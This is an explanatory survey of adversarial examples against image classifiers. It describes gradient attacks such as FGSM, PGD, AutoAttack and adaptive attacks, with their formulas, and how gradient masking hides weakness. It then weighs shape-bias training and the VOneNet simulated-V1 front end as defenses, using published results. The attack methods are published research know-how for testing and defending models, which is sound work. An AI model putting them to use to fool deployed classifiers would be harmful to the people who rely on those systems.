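# Making model perception more humanlike as a defense against adversarial inputs

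## Adversarial inputs and how robustness to them is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "container ship". Researchers have known since 2013 that very slight changes to the pixels, which most people would not notice, can change the label. A picture altered this way is an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually by a small amount, so that the model gets it wrong while a person would not. Speech and text systems have the same weakness, though most of the research concerns images.

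Thousands of papers study adversarial inputs, and some propose defenses based on the fact that people rarely make the mistakes these inputs cause in neural networks. If a network relied on the same image features as people do, the attacks might stop working. Judging this idea requires knowing precisely what an attacker does and how researchers measure success, because defenses in this field have often looked strong until someone attacked them properly.

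### The attacker's problem

Engineers train a classifier f by adjusting its internal weights to lower a loss L, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the correct label y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image x to raise the loss. With δ for the change to the image, the attacker's problem is:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

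The bound ε is called the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each pixel's color values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps. The most common budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Some studies limit the combined size of all the changes instead of the largest one, and scores under the two rules are not comparable.

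Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attacker alters each image within the budget, ε. A robust accuracy means little unless ε is reported with it. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested 144 models at budgets of 1/255 and below so that the scores would spread out instead of collapsing toward zero. Those scores are not comparable with results at 4/255.

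The usual test is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A gradient here gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows why changes this small can matter. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, so that a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 inputs. To push the score up, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each adjustment then moves the score in the same direction and none of them cancel. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 1/255:

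shift = ε × number of inputs × average weight size = (1/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

If the score is a log-odds, as in ordinary logistic regression, a shift of 5.9 takes the model from 95% confidence in "dog" to 95% confidence in "cat", even though no pixel value has changed by more than one step out of 255. The shift also grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each pixel remains no more visible.

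Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this model, because changes with random signs mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift from noise is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the attack. The attack works because all its changes line up with the weights.

Although deep networks are nonlinear, their loss is approximately linear in the pixels very close to a given image, with the gradient taking the place of the weights.

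### Gradient attacks and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses a linear approximation of the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps, because the gradient changes as the image changes. The attacker starts from a random perturbation inside the budget, takes a step of size α, cuts back any pixel value that has gone past ε, and computes the gradient again:

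δ(new) = clip(δ(old) + α × sign(gradient), between −ε and +ε)

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, treat FGSM and PGD as one update rule with different numbers of steps. They use ten steps of size 2/255 for training and 40 steps for most of their measurements.

Poorly chosen PGD settings make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack instead runs four attacks, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients. A model gets credit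 for an image only if all four attacks fail on it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, scores its entries with AutoAttack. The choice of attack can change a model's measured robustness. In a small demonstration on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, which copies the project's documentation, one model's robust accuracy on 50 images was 58% under an ordinary PGD attack and 52% under just two of AutoAttack's four components.

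### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Most of these attacks follow the gradient, so a defense can block them by making the gradient unreliable without removing the adversarial examples, a defect called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a mismatch between the local direction of the gradient and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. For example, a network's outputs can be so extreme that the computer rounds the loss to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD fails, but an attacker who switches to another loss function may succeed immediately.

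Randomness can mask gradients too. If a defense adds fresh noise to every input, the gradient differs on each run, and any single one may point in the wrong direction. An attacker can compute the gradient many times with different draws of the noise and follow the average, a technique called expectation over transformation. Its main drawback is the extra computing time. Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 draws for each step of their attack.

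An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. The attacker studies the defense to find the component that blocks the gradient, then gets around it. One way is to replace that component with a smoother one, compute the perturbation on the modified model, and apply it to the real one. With this kind of attack, Zhang and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of one defense on CIFAR-10 from 62% under AutoAttack to 11%. That defense combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, and its design draws partly on human vision.

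Researchers can also test whether an attack is strong enough to be informative. Zhang and colleagues describe retraining the defended model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. If the attack cannot find these examples, its failure against the original model is not evidence of robustness.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack score next to the lowest score anyone has obtained for it, which gives some idea of when AutoAttack is enough. The two scores are usually identical or within a few hundredths of a point for conventional adversarially trained networks, but the gap can be large for networks with unusual components. One model that keeps only the most active units in each layer fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% under a stronger attack, and another built around a differential equation fell from 71.3% to 64.2%.

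RobustBench generally accepts only defenses that have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and don't run an optimization loop when they classify, according to the documentation at Ecosyste.ms. Some defenses modeled on biological vision add random noise, so they don't meet these requirements. An AutoAttack score is only a first indication of their robustness, and an adaptive attack is the decisive test.

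### Adversarial training as the baseline

Any other defense has to be compared with adversarial training. For each batch of training images, engineers run an attack such as PGD against the current version of the model, then adjust the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. They have to repeat the attack for every batch because each adjustment changes which perturbations work. Mathematically, they choose weights that minimize the average loss after the attacker has maximized it.

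The repeated attacks make adversarial training compute-intensive. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. But adversarial training produces large gains in robustness that have held up under attack, which very few other defenses can match.

| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
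|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (Ecosyste.ms) | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top RobustBench entry (Ecosyste.ms) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are from April 2026, and the RobustBench figures for ImageNet are from March 2025. On CIFAR-10, a rival entry reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. Progress has been steady. The 2018 model that established PGD training scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard.

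The best scores depend on large amounts of data and computing. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, for a task with ten classes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) achieved the highest ImageNet score by training a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. They reduced the computing needed by training first on small images with a two-step attack and then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack, but the run still took about 12 times as much computing as the previous best model. The model is only partly protected against kinds of change that were absent from training. Its robust accuracy was 46.7% when the budget limited the sum of all the changes instead of the largest one.

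Scale may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to several hundred training runs and estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take around 10³⁰ operations. In their curves, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, apparently because attacks at this budget alter some images so much that people misclassify them too.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The table partly obscures this because its rows compare networks of different designs and sizes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. A humanlike defense could therefore be useful even with somewhat lower robust accuracy, if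 it lost less clean accuracy or needed much less computing. Its robust accuracy would have to be measured at the same perturbation budget and under an attack at least as strong.

### Corruptions and jailbreaks are different problems

Papers on humanlike vision often report corruption robustness, which is accuracy on images degraded by things like noise, blur or bad weather that nobody chose to fool the model. This differs from robustness to attack because, like the random noise in the linear example, such damage does not align with the model's weaknesses. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scores 0% under attack still classifies 73.46% of corrupted images correctly.

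Improving a model's accuracy under attack may not improve its accuracy on corrupted images, and vice versa. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly under heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the fog result is still a good reason not to substitute a corruption score for a test against attacks.

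A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Jailbreaks mostly concern language models and vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. There is often no budget ε, because the attacker can write a long, legible prompt. The model may read the prompt correctly and still comply, so better perception would not obviously fix the problem. Jailbreaks and failures of perception overlap when an attacker hides the jailbreak in an image as a perturbation that people cannot see.

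### The humanlike-perception hypothesis

Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of change that engineers anticipated. A network that perceived as people do would in principle resist any change that people cannot see, including kinds it was not trained on. Hoak and colleagues ask whether humanlike perception can make models more secure.

Intuitively, if a network used only cues that people also use, an attacker would have to change one of those cues to change its answer, and a person would see the difference. Ordinary networks do not meet this condition. For example, they rely heavily on texture, which has many small details an attacker can adjust, while people rely mainly on shape.

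The argument is strongest for a network that uses only human cues, but the available methods make a network only somewhat more humanlike by a particular measure. An attacker may need just one of the remaining nonhuman cues. Even a network that used only human cues could be vulnerable if it were more sensitive to them than people are. A person needs to see a change in the outline of a horse before doubting that it is a horse, but a network could add up faint evidence about the outline from thousands of pixels and change its answer long before anyone saw a difference. The linear example works regardless of what the weights represent.

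Zhang and colleagues warn that arguments based on the human visual system can help in designing a defense but are not reliable evidence that it is robust. Robustness also does not guarantee that a model is humanlike. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers still categorize many images differently from people.

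It is also hard to tell what caused a gain, because a method that makes a network more humanlike usually changes something else too. It may add noise, blur the training images or bring in extra data, and any of these could raise robust accuracy on its own. Separating these effects requires a control, such as a second network with the same noise or blur but nothing taken from human vision.

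## Training networks to rely on shape instead of texture

The best-known difference between people and image classifiers is that people rely more on shape and classifiers more on texture. Shape means an object's contours, and texture means a pattern that looks much the same all over, such as fur, bark or a shelf of identical bottles. For years many researchers assumed that convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image classifiers, combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But in some experiments the networks could still label images after researchers had destroyed the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which have contours but no texture.

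### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which cue matters more using images whose shape and texture suggest different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. All four networks in the study had classified every original picture correctly, so they could recognize either cue on its own.

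Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favored neither cue. The networks classified the same images. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 1,200 of these images, and its answer matches the shape 180 times, the texture 620 times and neither 400 times. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620) = 22.5%, which leaves out the 400 answers that matched neither. A network whose answers matched the shape 90 times, the texture 10 times and neither 1,100 times would have a shape bias of 90%, so a high score doesn't mean that a network is good at recognizing shapes.

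People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, had a shape bias of 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. In a control experiment, people still gave many shape answers when asked to ignore shape and name the texture.

### Stylized-ImageNet

The training data may explain much of the networks' preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects. Its top five guesses still included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Because texture works this well, training on these pictures does little to make a network learn shape.

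The researchers therefore built a version of ImageNet designed to make texture useless for classification. Each photograph keeps its label but takes on the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The technique passes both pictures through a neural network, which produces feature maps that record where particular patterns occur in each picture. The average and spread of the values in each map capture much of a picture's style, so the technique rescales the photograph's maps to match the painting's and converts the result back into pixels. This preserves most outlines. The 9 × 9 network, trained and tested on the new images, included the right label in its top five guesses only 10.0% of the time, which confirms that small patches are no longer enough to identify the object.

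A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on stylized and ordinary images together brought accuracy back to 74.6%, and further training on ordinary images alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original network. Training on images that sharpen gradually, as an infant's sight does, has since produced higher shape bias.

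Most of the shape bias disappeared, however. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 33% for the network trained on both kinds of image and about 20% for the one with the extra round, which is no higher than for an ordinary network. Shape bias in the finished network therefore can't explain the improvement in accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks and tested robustness only on images damaged in ways such as noise, reduced contrast, filtering and local distortion. The network trained only on stylized images did better than the ordinary one on every type of damage except blur. They also reported results on ImageNet-C, a set of 15 simulated corruptions usually scored by error rate relative to an older network's, so lower is better. The ordinary network scored 76.7, and the one trained on both ordinary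 and stylized images scored 69.3. But the network trained only on stylized images, by far the most shape-biased, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary one.

### Results under attack

Gavrikov and Keuper attacked the same networks in a comparison of 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in training. They used a white-box PGD attack with 40 steps and a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget, because ordinary networks get almost nothing right at larger budgets.

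| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | about 33% | 74.6% | 22.5% |
| The same, then ordinary images only | about 20% | 76.7% | 21.2% |
| Newer TorchVision recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training at 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% |
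| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% |

The network with a shape bias of 81% did worse under attack than the ordinary one. Its lower clean accuracy only partly explains this, because it also kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack, about 20% compared with 24% for the ordinary network. Training on both kinds of image raised accuracy under attack by four points. A newer general-purpose training recipe from the TorchVision software library raised it by more than 21 points and produced a network with a lower shape bias than the ordinary one. Across all the models trained without adversarial examples, shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy under this attack.

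These scores are probably too high. The attack's step size was 2/255, four times the budget, so every step pushed each pixel value to one end of its permitted range without testing the values in between. A better-tuned attack could only lower the scores, so it would not improve the shape-biased network's result.

The failure has two likely causes. First, the cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when both are at full strength. It doesn't measure how small a change to the outline can change the answer, which is what matters against an attacker. Second, the shape-biased network seems to recognize shape from fine detail. Blur hurt it more than it hurt the ordinary network, which Geirhos and colleagues tentatively attributed to a reliance on sharp edges. When Gavrikov and Keuper filtered out fine detail, the shape-biased network kept 56% of its accuracy on average, compared with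 63% for the ordinary one. A sharp edge may be only a pixel or two wide, so small changes to pixels can weaken it or create faint new edges.

### Does shape bias protect against corruption?

Shape may not explain the gains on corrupted images either. Stylizing a dataset makes texture uninformative, but it also makes the training images much more varied, which often improves robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two effects in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*

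They trained smaller networks on 20 ImageNet classes. For one network they replaced the photographs with edge maps (black-and-white drawings of the contours), which removes texture without adding variety of style. Other networks learned from stylized edge maps, or from stylized edge maps blended half and half with the original photographs. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs, and all had a clean accuracy of about 87%. The table shows their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on corrupted images. The shape-bias column applies the formula above to these counts.

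| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

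Edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest shape bias of any of the new methods. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They found the same pattern with three other network designs and in a test with 200 classes.

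Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs, because it gave more shape answers and lost more accuracy when they shuffled pieces of the image. By the standard formula it is less shape-biased, at 75% against 94% for the stylized-photograph network. The paper's conclusion holds on either measure, because the edge-map network is far more shape-biased than the ordinary one but no more robust.

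They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the settings that rescale and shift its internal signals, using stylized images. This roughly doubled its shape answers, from 63 to 130 out of 400. The original network had evidently already learned shape features but gave them little weight. If training for shape works mainly by changing the weight on existing features, the texture features may still be there for an attacker to use.

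In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) tested 39 ways of altering training images, such as rotating them, darkening them or adding simulated weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each alteration, then measured each network's shape bias and its accuracy on 17 sets of altered test images. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the five sets with changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on the 12 sets with noise, blur and similar damage. The gain on the first group is unsurprising, because silhouettes have no texture and one of the five sets is the cue-conflict test, which measures shape bias. These results, like those of Mummadi and colleagues, concern corrupted images and are not direct evidence about attacks.

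The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ELEAS, a method designed to reward the recognition of whole shapes. ELEAS creates each new training image by cutting a photograph into a 2 × 2 grid, shuffling the pieces and laying an edge map of a different photograph on top. The correct label is that of the edge map. The shuffled photograph gets about 80% of the weight in the blend on average, so the network has to pick out a faint but coherent outline from a strong background full of irrelevant edges.

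With ResNet-50, ELEAS reduced the relative error on ImageNet-C from 75.0 to 58.5, a bigger improvement than Stylized-ImageNet gave. It also raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 77.1%, so encouraging a network to use shape doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Among several networks, those with more internal features devoted to shape were also more robust to corruption, which Tripathi and colleagues take as evidence that shape sensitivity caused the gains.

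The correlation does not fully support that conclusion, because ELEAS also makes the training images much more varied. Mummadi and colleagues blended stylized edge maps with photographs, which also improved accuracy on corrupted images, although it raised shape bias less than their other methods did. But when they overlaid plain edge maps on the matching photographs, one network gained only about two points. The variety from blending may therefore not be enough to explain the ELEAS result, and learning to ignore misleading edges could itself help.

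None of the ELEAS tests involved an attacker. The method did raise ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.0% to 5.4%. Researchers often describe the images in this set as "natural adversarial examples", but they are unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Showing whether ELEAS helps against deliberate perturbations would require a white-box attack on the trained networks.

### Adversarial training raises shape bias

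The relationship looks much stronger in the other direction, from adversarial training to shape bias. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three networks on the cue-conflict images. The average shape bias was about 25% for the ordinary versions and 67% for the adversarially trained ones, even though the training didn't explicitly encourage the use of shape and the training images kept their original textures apart from the perturbations.

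Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 70%. Its accuracy under a PGD attack, with the combined size of all changes limited to 3, rose from 0.4% to 36.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 57.9%. Other tests confirmed the shift toward shape. When Chen and colleagues cut images into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shape but preserves most texture, the adversarially trained network did much worse than the ordinary one. It classified 22.3% of silhouettes correctly, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary network.

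Adversarial training could produce shape bias and robustness separately, so finding both in these networks does not show that shape bias makes them robust. An attacker limited to small changes can easily alter fine detail, so a network trained against attacks learns to disregard much of it. Because texture consists largely of fine detail, the network also relies less on texture, and more of its answers follow shape.

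The networks' filters give this explanation some support. A convolutional network begins by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made these first filters visibly smoother. A smooth filter averages neighboring pixels, so rapid changes from one pixel to the next tend to cancel out. When the researchers added random noise to images, the first layer of the adversarially trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network, removed most of it, while the ordinary version let it through. Smoothing can't be the full explanation, because ResNet-50's filters became slightly less smooth on average across all layers. But smoothing is a way to resist small perturbations that doesn't depend on recognizing shapes.

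A high shape bias on the cue-conflict test does not by itself make a network robust. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet gives it a shape bias of 81%, compared with 70% from adversarial training in the study by Chen and colleagues, yet the resulting network is less robust than an ordinary one. Stylized training could have a harmful side effect, such as reliance on sharp edges, that cancels out a real benefit of shape bias, so the result leaves open whether relying on coarse, blurry shape would help.

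Even among adversarially trained networks, more shape bias doesn't always go with more robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found that shape bias rose steadily with the training budget, from 37% at 0.5/255 to 72% at 8/255, but accuracy under their small attack peaked at a training budget of 1/255 and then fell. Much of the fall reflects lower accuracy on unaltered images, since the network trained at 8/255 classifies only 54.5% of them correctly and still gets nearly all of those right under attack.

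Adversarial training also does not bring the robustness to corruption that researchers have hoped to get from shape bias. Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, more shape-biased version, using images that both classified correctly when undamaged. After the images were corrupted, the ordinary version got 56.9% right and the adversarially trained one 48.8%. GoogLeNet showed a larger drop, and only AlexNet improved.

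### Shape bias in larger models

Newer models have moved some way toward human shape bias without being trained specifically for it. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare all the patches with one another, tend to be more shape-biased than convolutional networks. Training on images paired with captions increases shape bias further. CLIP is trained this way, and many vision-language models use it to process images. Its ViT-L/14 version has a shape bias of about 60%.

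Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, including versions of LLaVA, Gemini, Qwen-VL and GPT-4V, on the cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a list of the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. It was similar when they described the images in their own words, except for one model that scored 38%. People score 96% on the same images. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current systems may score differently.

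More data alone doesn't explain the change. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on an extra 100 million images, and its shape bias was 21%, the same as the ordinary network's.

The wording of the prompt also affects shape bias. By asking for the shape or the texture, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of one vision-language model between 49% and 72% with little effect on its accuracy. They found that the image encoder passes on information about both cues, and that the language model then tends to suppress one of them. This is a reason to doubt that a high shape bias protects such models. The image encoder typically computes the same features whatever the prompt asks, so if a perturbation distorts those features, the distortion would still reach the language model when the prompt asks about shape.

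A cue-conflict score is therefore a poor guide to whether a large model would resist attack. The ResNet-50 results support this. One network from work before Gavrikov and Keuper's, trained on heavily altered images but not adversarial examples, had a shape bias of 52%, close to the lower end of the vision-language models. It classified 40.4% of images correctly under the attack at 0.5/255, while a network adversarially trained at 1/255, with a slightly lower shape bias of 45%, classified 66.4% correctly. Settling the question for large models would require white-box attacks, at a stated budget, on models that differ in shape bias and as little else as possible.

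## A simulated primary visual cortex as the first layer

A network trained on altered images still learns its own features, and the new ones may be as easy to attack as the old. Engineers can instead build a fixed model of part of the visual system into the network. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is a natural place to start because it is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and neuroscientists have recorded the activity of its neurons in monkeys for decades.

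In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested how well the internal responses of 30 networks trained on ImageNet predicted those of 102 neurons in macaque V1. The better a network's predictions, the more accuracy it kept under weak white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that making a network more like V1 could make it more robust. However, the three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 best, although their training used no brain data, so robustness could instead be producing the similarity to V1. Building a simulated V1 into a network tests more directly whether the similarity improves robustness.

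### How the front end works

The resulting design, VOneNet, replaces the first block of a convolutional network with a model of V1 whose filters stay fixed during training.

The image first passes through a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out toward its edges. It responds strongly where the image has edges or stripes of a similar width and orientation. Apart from a constant, its weights are:

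weight(x, y) = exp(−x²/2a² − y²/2b²) × cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, f is the spatial frequency of the stripes, φ shifts them sideways, and a and b set the size of the patch. The front end has 512 channels, and the researchers drew each channel's orientation, frequency and size at random from published measurements of monkey neurons. The filters cover 25 × 25 pixels, compared with 7 × 7 in ResNet-50, so they vary much more in size and frequency than the filters an ordinary network learns.

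Half the channels then imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells, the two classic types of V1 neuron. A simple cell passes on the filter's output if it is positive and gives zero otherwise, so it responds only to stripes in the right position. A complex cell combines the outputs s₁ and s₂ of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

complex response = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

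If the stripes in the image move slightly, one output falls as the other rises, and the response stays about the same.

Finally, the front end adds random noise. A real neuron fires a different number of times on each viewing of the same picture, and the variance of that number is roughly equal to its mean. VOneNet copies this by changing each response r to:

noisy response = r + √r × z

where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The researchers first scale the responses to match the number of times V1 neurons fire in 25 milliseconds, which averages 0.324 when the animal sees an image. The typical noise at that level is √0.324 ≈ 0.57, so it is larger than the response itself. The noise stays on during both training and testing. The later layers learn from ImageNet in the ordinary way.

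### Gains against very small perturbations

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNets from ResNet-50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, which imitates the sequence of brain areas that supports object recognition. They attacked each network with 64 steps of PGD under three kinds of limit, each with a weak and a strong setting. One kind limited the largest change to any pixel value, to 1/1020 or 1/255, and the other two limited the combined size of the changes. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered picture would round the perturbation away.

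All three networks became more robust. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 next to two other defenses. The attack column averages the results across all six settings, and the combined score averages the attack and corruption columns.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% |
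| VOneNet version | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| Adversarial noise and stylized images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% |

The V1 front end raised the combined score by 18 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 points. Nearly all of the gain came from attacked images, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points, and in simulated fog it fell from 43.6% to 30.1%.

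VOneNet looks almost as robust as the adversarially trained network in this table, but the attack budgets are much smaller than the one that network was trained to resist. Small budgets also favor networks with high clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network kept about 84% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 71% for VOneNet. At a budget of 1/255, VOneNet classified about 30% of images correctly and the ordinary network about 1%. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, VOneNet's accuracy fell almost to chance.

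### Which parts matter

Each component corresponds to something in V1, so the researchers could remove one at a time and retrain the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete VOneNet.

| Change to the front end | Under attack | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly instead of from monkey data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
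| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, VOneNet's accuracy under attack is 20.5%, only about four points above the ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's gain on the combined score, so the filters and noise together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

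Basing the filter settings on monkey measurements made no clear difference to accuracy under attack. Drawing the settings evenly from the same ranges instead changed accuracy by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Similarity to V1, as the researchers measured it, doesn't explain the robustness either. VOneNet predicted the responses of the V1 neurons about equally well with and without noise, but its accuracy under attack differed by 30 points.

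Matching the monkey data may matter more for corrupted images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared the two ways of choosing filters with the noise removed, using a smaller network and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The evenly drawn filters gave 8.7% lower accuracy on corrupted images, in relative terms, than the monkey-based ones, and did worse on all 15 types of corruption. The experiment included no attacks.

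*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather et al., 2021) explained the protective effect of noise by comparing different networks' internal responses to clean and perturbed images. An adversarially trained network keeps its responses to slightly different versions of a picture close together. VOneNet's responses spread out more, but the noise also spreads out its responses to the clean picture, so the two sets overlap. A small perturbation then produces responses that the clean picture could have produced by chance, and the later layers learned to handle those during training. A larger perturbation pushes the responses outside the overlap, which fits the collapse at 4/255.

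In the same study, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every unit worked about as well as noise that grew with the unit's response. This suggests that the noise is necessary but doesn't have to resemble that of real neurons.

### Attacking a network that adds noise

Noise also makes the result harder to trust. It can mask the gradient, and an image near the boundary between two classes may fool the network on one run but not the next.

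Real neurons fire a whole number of times, and a network that imitated this exactly would have no usable gradient, so Dapello and colleagues used the continuous formula above. Since z does not depend on the image, the attacker can compute the gradient through the noise. They averaged ten gradients at every step of PGD. This lowered VOneNet's accuracy at 1/255 from 36.4% to 30.3%, so an attack without averaging would have overstated its robustness.

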